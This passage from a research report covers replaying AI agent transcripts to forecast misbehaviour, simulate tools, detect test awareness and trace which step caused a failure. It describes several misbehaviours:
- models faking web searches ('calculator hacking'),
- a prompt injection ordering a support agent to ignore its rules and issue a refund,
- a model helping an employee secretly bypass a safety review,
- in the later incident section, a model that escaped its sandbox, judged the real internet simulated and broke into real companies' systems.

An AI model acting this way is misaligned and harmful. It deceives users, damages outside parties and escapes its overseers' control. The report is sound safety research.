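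1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and cut each one off after a user's message. The part that remains is the prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next turn.
3. Search the new turns for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Have another model grade each turn for the known kinds. The share of turns with a given misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model, and compare.

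Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in the GPT-5 series. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The graders tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool results. The researchers finalised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before looking at the real rates, and made those for earlier models in hindsight.

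The method was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92 percent), while OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, got 7 right (54 percent). The gap was narrower across all 27 cases, including those with small changes: the simulation got 20 right (74 percent) and the usual test got 16 (59 percent).

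The simulation was less useful for predicting exact rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, so for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 turns, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that it would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66), though they came closer in 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they came closer in 8. That is encouraging, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change.

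The simulation's worst forecast was for the rate of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better guess. Yet calculator hacking is also the method's best success at finding a new behaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that searching simulated conversations would have revealed it before release.

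### Where the forecasting errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people's conversations have changed since the old model was in use, or because the replay environment differs from the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue its own past conversations. The model and conversations are unchanged in this replay, so any gap between its results and the real rate comes from the environment.

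Let r(X→Y) be the rate when model X continues conversations that people had with model Y, and r(X) the real rate for model X. Then

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first factor on the right is the error from using old prefixes, and the second is the error from the environment. The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference in the software that ran the model, which they have since corrected.

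This is good news for replays, because engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can predict what customers will ask next year. But these models were all chat assistants in the same series, released within months of one another, and a new product could change people's requests much more.

Before switching models, the airline could apply the method to 10,000 past chats, cutting each one off at the request to cancel and counting how often the new model's first call is a cancellation instead of a lookup. This would need no tool simulator, because the count depends only on the first call. But if the model looks up the booking first, it needs a result before it can continue. The ChatGPT study also regenerated only one turn per conversation and counted misbehaviour, not the damage it would have caused. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000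 messages.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Coding agents are a harder case, since a single run can involve hundreds of tool calls. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 transcripts of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 took over from GPT-5.4 partway through each task, and GPT-5.4 served as the tool simulator, with four aids:

- **The original transcript.** If the new agent repeats a recorded call, the simulator can return the recorded result, including passing faults such as a lost connection. This helps less once the agent takes a different path.
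- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator can run commands on a copy of the project, as long as they don't need the network.
- **Past tool results.** A searchable database of calls from other conversations shows what each tool's results usually look like.
- **Read-only network access.** The simulator can consult online services without changing anything.

To test realism, the researchers gave a discriminator based on GPT-5.4 two continuations of the same conversation and asked it to pick the real one. Without the aids, it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The discriminator was a meaningful test because the researchers had used AI agents to improve its prompt, along with the simulator's, over eight rounds.

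Even so, fooling the discriminator does not show that the simulated consequences are right. Suppose the airline's agent looks up a booking that the simulator has no record of. The simulator might return this morning's date or last week's. Both look normal, so the discriminator cannot tell which is right, but the refund is correct only with this morning's date. A simulator that always returned this morning's date could fool every discriminator and hide every improper refund.

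An average can also hide rare failures. If a simulator were indistinguishable from reality in 99 percent of runs and obviously fake in the other 1 percent, it would fool the discriminator 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 percent of the time, which matches the reported figure. For near misses, that 1 percent could include most of the runs that matter. The aids are also weaker in those runs. The original run ended without harm, so its transcript contains no result for the harmful call, and read-only access can't show the effect of a change. Running commands on a copy of the code gives much better evidence because the commands can actually break the copy.

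*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) proposes judging a simulator by whether the agent makes the same decisions as in the real environment, rather than by how similar the text looks. OpenAI has some evidence of this kind from GPT-5.4, which misbehaved at roughly the real rates when it continued its own coding transcripts with simulated tools. This supports using the simulator to study what the agent does, but it doesn't test whether the simulated damage is accurate.

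### Whether agents recognise a replay

A replay is of little use if the agent detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read whole transcripts of its own work and classify each as real use or a test. It labelled 5.38 percent of real conversations and 5.12 percent of simulated ones as tests, compared with between 98.9 and 100 percent of ordinary tests. Many of the ordinary tests were recognisable because they contained exam-style questions or asked for a file called solution.py.

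References to someone testing the model's alignment appeared in its reasoning in 0.018 percent of real conversations and 0.007 percent of simulated ones, but in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of runs in two groups of alignment tests.

These results strongly support starting from real conversations instead of invented ones, but they may not apply to near-miss replays. Only the last turn of each simulated conversation was new, so most of the text was real. A near-miss replay changes a fact, and if the related records no longer match, the agent may suspect a test and check more carefully than it would with a real customer. So engineers should measure test awareness again for each kind of perturbation.

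### A public version built on WildChat

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrote the last turn of 100,000 conversations.

The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9 percent of the time. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error on the misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though chance could explain that difference.

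WildChat is much less useful for studying agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors in the six categories closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages. An outside auditor could learn something from these conversations about how a model chats, but almost nothing about whether it checks a booking before cancelling it.

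### How errors grow over a run

If a simulator gets each tool result right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake spoils the run, the chance of a correct run of n steps is pⁿ. With p = 0.99, that is 82 percent for 20 steps and 37 percent for 100. *PAN 2* (2026) found that errors compounded in a similar way in models that simulate the world as video. Even the best models failed to carry out at least one step in about two out of three simulated plans.

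Mistakes can also cause further mistakes, because the simulator builds on its own earlier results. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* using Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write secret orders that all take effect at once. They had GPT-6-Sol predict the board five rounds ahead and scored its placement of the pieces out of 100.

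| Information given to the model | Score when it starts each round from the true board | Score when it builds on its own predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Every player's orders | 96.4 | 83.4 |
| One player's orders | 86.6 | 53.9 |

The second row is closer to the airline's situation, since nobody knows what the reservation system's other users will do. Not knowing other people's actions was a serious problem even over a single round. Given only one player's orders, the model scored 83.3, hardly better than the 81.5 for assuming that nothing would move.

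But errors do not always accumulate this badly. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on tens of thousands of recorded runs to simulate an environment. They let agents act inside the simulation, repeated the same actions in the real environment, and compared the success rate with that of agents that had worked only in the real environment. In three text games with fixed rules, one of the trained simulators preserved between 91 and 96 percent of the agents' real success rate. In WebShop, an imitation online shop with a huge range of search results, it preserved 67 percent. Starting the simulation from real search results raised the figure for one agent from 56 percent to nearly 100.

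The simulators did worse with weaker agents, whose actions were less like those in the training data. This is a concern for near misses because often no recorded agent took the harmful branch.

### Coherent simulations that are wrong

Long and colleagues show how misleading a coherent simulation can be. They had an agent do household tasks from the text game ALFWorld and science tasks from the text game SciWorld, while a language model simulated both games. They then repeated the agent's actions in the real games.

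| Game and simulator | Tasks completed in the simulation | Tasks completed when repeated in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, plain prompt | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, plain prompt | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 87.5% | 60% |

In one ALFWorld run, the agent tried to put down a tissue box with a command that the game does not support. The plainly prompted simulator reported that the box was in place, and its later responses were consistent with that. In the real game, the agent would still have been holding the box. The researchers' system, Trace2Env, first uses past transcripts to compile a reference book on how the environment behaves, and it also keeps a written record of the current state. Trace2Env correctly responded that nothing had happened, and the agent then found the right command.

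A model simulating a tool can return the right result but get the system's new state wrong. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the full state of a simulated system and the tool's code, and asked for both the result and the new state. When the action changed nothing, the models got the state right at least 97 percent of the time. When it changed something, their accuracy fell sharply. DeepSeek-V3.2 got the new state right 22 percent of the time when one or two items changed, 8.5 percent for three to six items, and 4 percent for seven to twelve. For three to six items, it still wrote the correct tool result 76.5 percent of the time.

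In a near-miss replay, this could hide the harm completely. The simulated bank might confirm a $300 refund without reducing the airline's balance, and a check of the final state would then find no loss. Liu and colleagues set a strict standard, counting a single wrong value as failure even though some values, such as clock times, may be impossible to infer. They also turned off the models' reasoning for these tests. Even so, engineers should keep the state in ordinary software where they can, rather than rely on a language model to remember it.

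### Predicting bad outcomes as well as good ones

Many simulators report success too often. In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) checked 9,216 simulated shopping runs against the real WebShop software. The simulator gave the wrong outcome for 4.4 to 14.0 percent of runs, depending on the agent. False successes were 2.9 to 10.9 times as common as false failures.

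Other tool simulators have shown similar faults. *Gecko* (2026) criticises an earlier simulator for answering requests that a real server would reject as invalid. *MCP-Persona* (2026) found that its baseline simulator returned generic error messages instead of the server's own codes, and that tools simulated in code were more faithful.

Simulated videos of robots show this tendency too. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), the instructions specified that a robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but the video showed it succeeding. The paper attributes this to training data in which most attempts succeed. Just making a simulator more pessimistic does not solve the problem, because it can also make the simulator underrate actions that work. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes attempts that lowered predictions for successful actions as well as failing ones.

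The bias towards success is not universal. Mao and colleagues counted 97 false failures and 45 false successes in ALFWorld. Models can also overestimate danger. *SafePred* (2026), which uses world models to warn computer-using agents about risky actions, found that weaker models often classified reasonable exploration as high risk.

A bias towards success could push the estimated harm either way, because completing a task is different from avoiding harm. If the simulated bank pays a refund that the real bank would have refused, the replay overstates the harm. The replay understates the harm if a simulated database update finishes when the real one would have crashed halfway and corrupted the records. Human reviewers can catch overstated harm by examining the harms that a simulation produces, as they did for ToolEmu. Understated harm is harder to catch because reviewers see nothing wrong in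 the simulation.

### Does a what-if replay report only the simulator's assumptions?

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a world model that the Qwen team trained on more than 10 million recorded runs. Engineers can write conditions into its instructions, such as a computer with 2 GB of free disk space. That condition is tedious to create on a real machine and usually impossible to create on another company's server. With a simulator, engineers can try hundreds of such conditions with little effort or risk. The paper also reports that training agents under controlled conditions like these improved them more than training in real environments alone.

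A sceptic could argue that such a replay teaches nothing about the world:

1. A simulator works only from its training, its instructions and the material that engineers give it.
2. The harmful branch never happened, so the transcript does not record its consequences.
3. If the instructions state the consequences, the simulator returns what the engineers wrote. If they don't, it fills them in with whatever its training makes likely.
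4. Either way, the replay reports an assumption about the consequences.

The disk example supports the third step. Besides the disk space, its instructions specify that a software installation will finish downloading and then fail, and they give the exact error message. A replay under these instructions can't show whether a nearly full disk would really cause that error. Ni and colleagues also accept that logs alone cannot establish the effect of an action that nobody took. They changed one player's orders in Diplomacy and checked the predictions against the game's rules. When the new orders made no difference to the next board, GPT-6-Sol still predicted a difference 40 percent of the time, and 83 percent of the time when it was also given the other players' orders.

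The argument is too broad, because some assumptions are better supported than others. Trace2Env's results in ALFWorld held up almost completely in the real game, so its predictions there were more than guesses. A simulator that engineers have checked against many real results deserves some trust for similar calls, but much less for a consequence unlike anything in the recorded runs.

The argument also doesn't cast doubt on what the agent itself did. Suppose engineers tell the simulator to return last week's booking date, and the agent pays the refund anyway. The engineers chose the date, but the agent decided to pay, and the written policy is enough to show that the refund was improper. The simulator only had to present a possible date believably. Its assumptions matter when the harm depends on what happens next, such as whether the bank would have blocked the payment.

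It therefore makes sense to simulate as little as possible. *Firefly* (2026) describes a cautious design in which a language model matches the agent's call to a recorded one, even if the wording differs slightly, and returns an error if none fits. In its evaluation, 78.9 percent of the responses that reached the agent were exact copies of real ones. Like a simpler cache, this design can't handle new behaviour by the agent.

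The airline could run its real lookup and cancellation code on a copy of the database, and simulate only the bank and the customer. It could then replay the cancellation three times from the same point: once with the bank accepting the refund, once with the bank refusing it, and once with the bank failing to respond. If the agent orders an improper refund every time, the finding about its conduct does not depend on the simulator. But the airline loses money only if the bank pays. The bank's records are a better guide to how often that happens than a language model's output.

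## Finding the step and the condition on which the outcome depended

Suppose the airline replays the cancellation with last week's booking date, and the agent pays an improper refund. To prevent such refunds, engineers need to know which step led to this one. The outcome is often decided before the step that does the damage. In Shah's example, a support agent receives a message with an embedded instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The call that issues the refund only carries out the decision made in the previous step.

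### Redrawing one step at a time

Shah's software, Causal Agent Replay, tests each step in turn:

1. Restore the situation just before the step, with all earlier actions as recorded.
2. Let the agent choose again at that step and continue to the end. Repeat this many times.
3. Compare how often these replays end in harm with what happened in the original run.

Engineers can use the software's other operations, such as forcing an action or replacing a tool result, in the same way. For a run that ended in harm, the effect of step k is

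effect(k) = 1 − P(harm | earlier steps held fixed, step k redrawn).

The table applies this to the replay with the old booking date. It assumes that the agent skips the lookup 80 percent of the time and, when it does, always pays the refund.

| Step redrawn | Replays that end in an improper refund | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting the customer | 80% | 20 points |
| Deciding to skip the lookup | 80% | 20 points |
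| Cancelling and refunding | 100% | 0 |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

A replay that starts at the greeting also resamples every later step, including the decision about the lookup, so the greeting seems to matter as much as that decision even though it doesn't. Shah solves this by choosing the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, called the point of commitment. Here it is the decision to skip the lookup, because after that the agent always pays.

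The step that the rule picks can depend on the number of replays. With only five replays from the lookup decision, all five would end in a refund about a third of the time (0.8⁵), and engineers would wrongly conclude that the decision had no effect. With 20 replays, this would happen about 1 percent of the time. But a very large number of replays can also mislead. If the agent notices its mistake while writing the confirmation in 1 run out of 100, enough replays will reveal that small effect and shift the point of commitment to the confirmation. Engineers would still do better to fix the lookup, so they should consider the size of each effect as well as the step that the rule picks.

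Shah tested the rule on a simulated three-step process whose middle step was decisive, and the rule correctly identified that step. This shows that the calculation works, but not how well it works on long runs by real agents.

### When either of two checks would have been enough

Suppose another agent looks up a booking before cancelling it and checks the payment date before issuing a refund. Either check is enough to stop an improper refund for an old booking.

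| Booking lookup | Payment check | Improper refund? |
|---|---|---|
| Done | Done | No |
| Skipped | Done | No |
| Done | Skipped | No |
| Skipped | Skipped | Yes |

If the agent did both checks and engineers remove one at a time, the outcome doesn't change, so neither check seems to matter. If the agent skipped both and engineers restore one at a time, either check prevents the refund, so each omission seems fully responsible. Each then has an effect of 1, for a total of 2, although there was only one refund.

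The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the people who jointly produced it, avoids both errors. Let v(S) be the probability of harm when the agent skips the checks in the set S. The Shapley value of check i is the average of

v(S with i added) − v(S)

over every order in which the checks could be removed, where S contains the checks removed before i. If engineers remove the lookup first, it adds nothing, and removing the payment check then adds 1. In the opposite order, the lookup adds 1. Each check therefore gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, and the shares add up to the one refund.

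Shah tested this on a simulated process that ended badly only if both of two steps went wrong. The probability of a bad ending was 1 with both mistakes held fixed and 0.09 with both steps redrawn, leaving a difference of 0.91 to divide among the steps. The software assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps, close to the exact share of 0.455 each, and about zero to an irrelevant third step. Redrawing one step at a time would have assigned them 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to 1.61, well over the 0.91 available.

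These shares measure responsibility and do not predict the effect of a repair. In the airline example, restoring either check prevents the whole loss, not half of it. Calculating the shares also takes a lot of computation, because 20 steps have more than a million possible combinations. Shah's software samples random orders and stops when it reaches a set limit.

### Testing a diagnosis by repairing the run

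Another way to test a diagnosis is to change the suspected step and see whether the agent then succeeds. Canale and Soulis turned this into a benchmark, ReplayRCA, in their simulated back office. A model reads a failed run, which has 66 steps on average, and names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the situation before that step and carries out the replacement, and the original agent then continues alone. The researchers call the score causal repair:

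causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the agent's original action.

Each rate comes from five replays. Replaying the original action serves as a placebo, and comparing against it removes successes that the agent would have had on a second try anyway. Even when the researchers picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded.

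In one run, the agent failed because its email about a customer's compensation was incomplete. Seven models rewrote the email, which raised the number of successful continuations from one of five to all five. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier, which lowered the number from three of five to none.

Across 62 failures, Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5, the lowest-scoring, raised it by 32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired in any attempt, perhaps because they contained several independent mistakes.

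Repairing a run at one step does not prove that the agent first went wrong there. If an airline's agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, engineers can repair the run by making it read the policy or by correcting the payment. ReplayRCA counts both repairs equally. The earlier repair is probably more useful to the airline, since the agent will need the policy for other customers too.

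*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a repair to improve the diagnosis. A model names a suspect step, and the software replays the run with a corrective message written for that diagnosis. If the outcome changes, the model uses the result to refine its choice of step. The method located errors more accurately than other methods using the same model on all four benchmarks tested. But a corrective message can give the agent new information, so the run may succeed because the message helped, even if the step was not at fault. REFLECT checks for this by testing placebo messages and messages at the wrong step. ReplayRCA limits the problem by discarding or shortening the free text in a replacement action.

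Other methods differ in what they change. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces an action with a known correct one and uses the results to train a small model that finds errors without replays. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, DoVer edits a plan or message at a saved point, and CausalFlow replaces a step and predicts what would follow when it can't run it.

### How well can a judge find the step by reading?

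Asking a model to read the transcript and name the decisive step is much easier, since nobody has to restore anything, but the results have been poor. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs with labelled errors. When GPT-4o read the whole transcript at once, it named the labelled step in 14.8 percent of the automatically generated cases and 6.9 percent of the handmade ones. The researchers suggest that later steps often look worse than the original mistake. One wrong click can lead to a long series of visible errors, and the model may blame the last of them. Their method, which uses a model's internal signals to trace errors back to earlier steps, reached 47.6 and 34.5 percent on the same two sets.

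The labels are also a problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that someone who only reads a finished transcript can't tell a cause of failure from something that merely happened in the same run. They cite a study of 150 runs that found verification failures in many successful runs too, so a missing check may have nothing to do with why a particular run failed.

A judge can also match the labels by guessing. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step matched the label 67 to 96 percent of the time on three sets of customer-service runs. They then used replays to look for a step after which the correct actions could no longer complete the task. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1 percent) had one. In most of the others, the agent had given up while success was still possible, so the label marked the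 point where it stopped. Among failures with a verified step, always naming the last step of the run did little better than chance.

In ReplayRCA, Canale and Soulis scored each model on repair and also on agreement, meaning how often it chose the same step as most of the other models. GPT-6 Astra came first on agreement but eighth on repair, and the two rankings were only moderately correlated (0.43). Repair matters more to a developer who wants to fix an agent, as long as the environment can be restored accurately enough to measure it.

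### Creating failures from successes

One way to get reliable labels is to cause the failure deliberately. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) starts with a successful run, replays it exactly up to a chosen step, injects an error there, and lets the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the researchers kept only the errors that turned success into failure, so they knew which step was responsible. The dataset contains 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks and 15 agent frameworks, with 18 kinds of error.

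The labels are much better grounded than a reader's opinion, but the injected errors can be too easy to recognise. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step separately. It found every injected error in the 311 runs of one agent and 95.2 percent of those in the 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found 58.8 percent in the first set. The classifier couldn't have compared the faulty step with earlier ones, so it must have been detecting traces of the injection. In 310 of the 311 runs in the first set, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the error.

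Natural errors don't have such convenient traces. In another benchmark, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a classifier that saw only the current turn. On injected errors, the classifier was right 65.7 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 48.1 percent. On natural errors, the classifier was right 20.0 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 54.5 percent. The two sets also covered different kinds of task, which may explain part of the difference in results. Even so, a tool that finds injected errors may be of little use on an agent's own mistakes.

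### Starting from a near miss

Most of these tools look for a way to repair a failure, whereas finding near misses requires looking for the smallest plausible change that would make a successful run fail.

Redrawing the steps of the original airline run would reveal nothing, because the customer was honest. Engineers therefore have to find the condition before they can find the step:

1. Change a condition that the agent had not checked, such as the booking date, and replay the run.
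2. Compare the rate of harm with the rate in unchanged replays.
3. If the change leads to harm, treat the failed replay as an ordinary failure and look for its decisive step.

The third stage needs no new methods, and the table with the greeting and the lookup is an example of it. The first stage is harder than a search for repairs. A repair has a definite goal, whereas almost any success will fail if engineers change enough. They need a way to rank the changes, and one option is to multiply how common a condition is by the harm it adds:

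priority(c) = D(c) × [P(harm | c) − P(harm | unchanged)].

If 1 in 1,000 customers misstates the date and 80 percent of replays with an old date end in an improper refund, the priority is 8 in 10,000. A change that always causes harm but occurs once in 10 million requests has a much lower priority, unless the harm is enormous.

Some near misses become failures only when two conditions change. Suppose a careful agent always looks up the booking, but trusts the customer when the lookup tool is down. If engineers change only the date, the agent finds it and refuses the refund. If they disable only the tool, the agent correctly refunds an honest customer. Making both changes leads to an improper refund. If the tool is down for 1 in 200 requests, independently of what customers say, this combination occurs once in 200,000 requests. The airline could reasonably ignore it at the earlier threshold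 of 1 in 10,000, but a hospital might not be able to ignore a similar risk to its records. Testing every pair among 50 conditions requires 1,225 combinations.

When a success depended on the agent's random choices, engineers can reverse Shah's rule and look for the latest step at which redrawing the agent's choice still leads to harm. In the earlier example, the agent refused a dishonest customer's refund but paid it in seven of ten replays. If the agent never pays once it has seen the date, the original run succeeded because the agent happened to look the date up. Shah tested the rule only for finding the causes of bad outcomes, so the reversed rule still needs testing.

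*Who&When Pro* comes closest to a near-miss search because it turns successes into failures. But it changes the agent's behaviour rather than the facts the agent failed to check, and it doesn't estimate how often each error would occur in practice. Its results support replaying a success up to a point and then changing something, although they don't show that a search can find the conditions that matter in real use.

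Starting from successes may become more important as agents improve, because a developer with a strong agent has few failures to study and many successes. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect new failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, they found only three in 210 first attempts that recurred when the agent tried the task again. Each of those three runs usually succeeded when replayed.

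### Testing explanations by editing prompts

CHIVE, a system from Anthropic's fellowship programme, automates a search for conditions, though it changes prompts and not databases or tools. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built it to find and explain surprising behaviour:

1. Collect 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations in WildChat.
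2. Have another model read the responses and flag an unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an agent run 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt and measures how much more or less often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a separate judge assess how well the experiments support the explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min). It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", so the misleading names were a major cause. In a more worrying case, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review, and CHIVE traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

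The researchers used these experiments to test whether tools that read a model's internal activity help predict the effect of an edit. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was 15 points or less. None of the three tools improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. Their output often described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive. Running the edited prompt, where possible, is a better way to find out what the edit does.

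Training worked better. Two models trained to predict how edits would change their own behaviour improved on new cases, including some from a different source of prompts. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training. The researchers found no sign that a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same data could.

CHIVE could suggest conditions for a near-miss search cheaply, at about $1 to $2 per investigation. Developers could tell it to flag skipped checks instead of surprising answers. But only about 9 percent of its prompts came from agent transcripts, and the researchers selected cases with clear causes for their main tests. CHIVE is also poorly suited to rare behaviour. If an agent does something harmful in 1 of 100 replays, there is only a 26 percent chance of seeing it at least once in 30 responses.

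### Where to spend the replays

Testing F changes at each step of a T-step run, with N replays per change, takes T × F × N replays. The average run in ReplayRCA has 66 steps, so testing ten changes per step with 20 replays each would take 13,200 replays.

Finding the condition first requires far fewer replays. Testing ten conditions from a single point takes 200 replays. If one of them leads to harm, redrawing each of the 66 steps under that condition takes another 1,320. Engineers can reduce the number further by testing only the steps just before irreversible actions, such as refunds and emails. ReplayRCA's runs had an average of 17 such steps, which would take 340 replays instead of 1,320. This could miss a crucial decision the agent made earlier. But when GPT-6.1 Sol was free to choose any step to repair, it chose one just before an irreversible action in 90 percent of its valid answers.

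A predictor can narrow the choice further. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, measured the effect of deleting individual events from recorded runs. They then trained a small statistical model to predict these effects from 13 features, such as how many other events depend on an event and how uncertain the agent seemed. The model runs in milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

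| Method of choosing five events | Share of the most influential events found | Replays per run |
|---|---|---|
| The last five events | 29% | 0 |
| Five random events | 45% | 0 |
| Earlier, simpler predictor | 73% | 0 |
| New predictor, on unfamiliar kinds of run | 93% | 0 |
| Choosing with the help of replays | 91% | 11.8 |

The new predictor did as well as a method that used about 12 replays per run, and the replays it saves add up to a large number over a million runs. Most of the runs came from adapted question-answering and coding datasets, and the replays had no randomness, so the predictor may be less accurate for real agents.

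The predictor also learned from the effects of deleting events under the recorded conditions. In the airline's near miss, the important event is a lookup that never happened, so there is nothing to delete. Such a predictor would be more useful after engineers have changed the booking date and the replay has failed. To choose which conditions to change, they would need a predictor trained on successful runs that failed when replayed with a condition changed.

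## Replays of transcripts from real incidents

Most of the experiments described so far replayed simulated tasks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) replayed runs in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. A month later, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published replays of an incident from its own testing.

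### A stop that rarely happened again

In one of Anthropic's runs, an internal research model worked on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a target machine and retrieve secret data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. When the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, the model went looking for it, reached the real internet and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then broke into neighbouring systems, which it took for other competitors' targets. Several hundred actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

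The model in this transcript stopped without anyone telling it to, but it had already broken in and downloaded files, so the run was not a near miss in the full sense. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it stopped and let it take up to 10 actions, it backed off in only 5.5 percent of the replays. Nothing in the model's situation had changed, so the original stop was a lucky result of its own random choices.

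The researchers then replayed edited versions of the situation. In some, they changed what the model had read. In others, they used a prefill, meaning they wrote the opening of the model's next piece of reasoning and let the model continue.

| Change before the replay | Replays in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's name and other details made to look fictitious | 0% |
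| Prefill asserting that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Neutral prefill | 14% |
| Prefill asserting that the situation is real | 100% |

The neutral prefill is the right comparison for the other two because interrupting the model's reasoning may itself have an effect. The gap between 14 and 100 percent is still large. The model always stopped when its reasoning stated that the company was real, so the original run probably ended well because the model happened to write that down. However, a model may give more weight to a statement in its own reasoning than to the same fact in a tool result, so the 100 percent doesn't show how the model would respond to better evidence from its environment.

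The fall from 5.5 percent to zero is less informative, because a model whose rate was still 5.5 percent would by chance produce no stops in 50 replays about 6 percent of the time.

Poor replays could also have contributed to the low rate of recurrence, but they can't fully explain it. Misleading results from the tool simulator might have led the model to carry on when it would have stopped in reality. In the original run, though, the model backed off in the same turn where the replays begin, before a replay would have given it any simulated results.

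When Anthropic replayed the earlier part of the run in which the model tested whether the internet was real, the model repeated its mistake 75 percent of the time, concluding that it was in a simulation. When the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the real targets, but it always began looking for other targets that might be simulated.

The researchers got much better results when they added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. The model then gave up within four turns in every replay that started from the point where its target had shut down. When replays started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within 10 turns in 40 percent of them.

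### Would the model have stopped eventually?

The 5.5 percent covers only the next 10 actions. If the model had another chance to stop in every later window of 10 actions, and each chance was independent of the others, the probability that it would have stopped within n windows is

1 − 0.945ⁿ.

About half of all runs (49 percent) would stop within 12 windows, or another 120 actions. That is still a long time, given that the model spent roughly 250 actions in the original run breaking into neighbouring systems and their cloud accounts.

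At the other extreme, the decisions could be fully correlated. A language model reads its own earlier reasoning, so once it has written that the company is just another exercise target, it may never reconsider. In that case, 5.5 percent of runs would stop in the first window and the rest would continue indefinitely. The middle row of this table shows one of many intermediate cases, in which half of the runs have an 11 percent chance of stopping in each window and the other half never stop.

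| Assumption | Stopped within 1 window | Within 12 windows | Within 50 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | 5.5% | 49% | 94% |
| Half of runs can stop, half never do | 5.5% | 38% | 50% |
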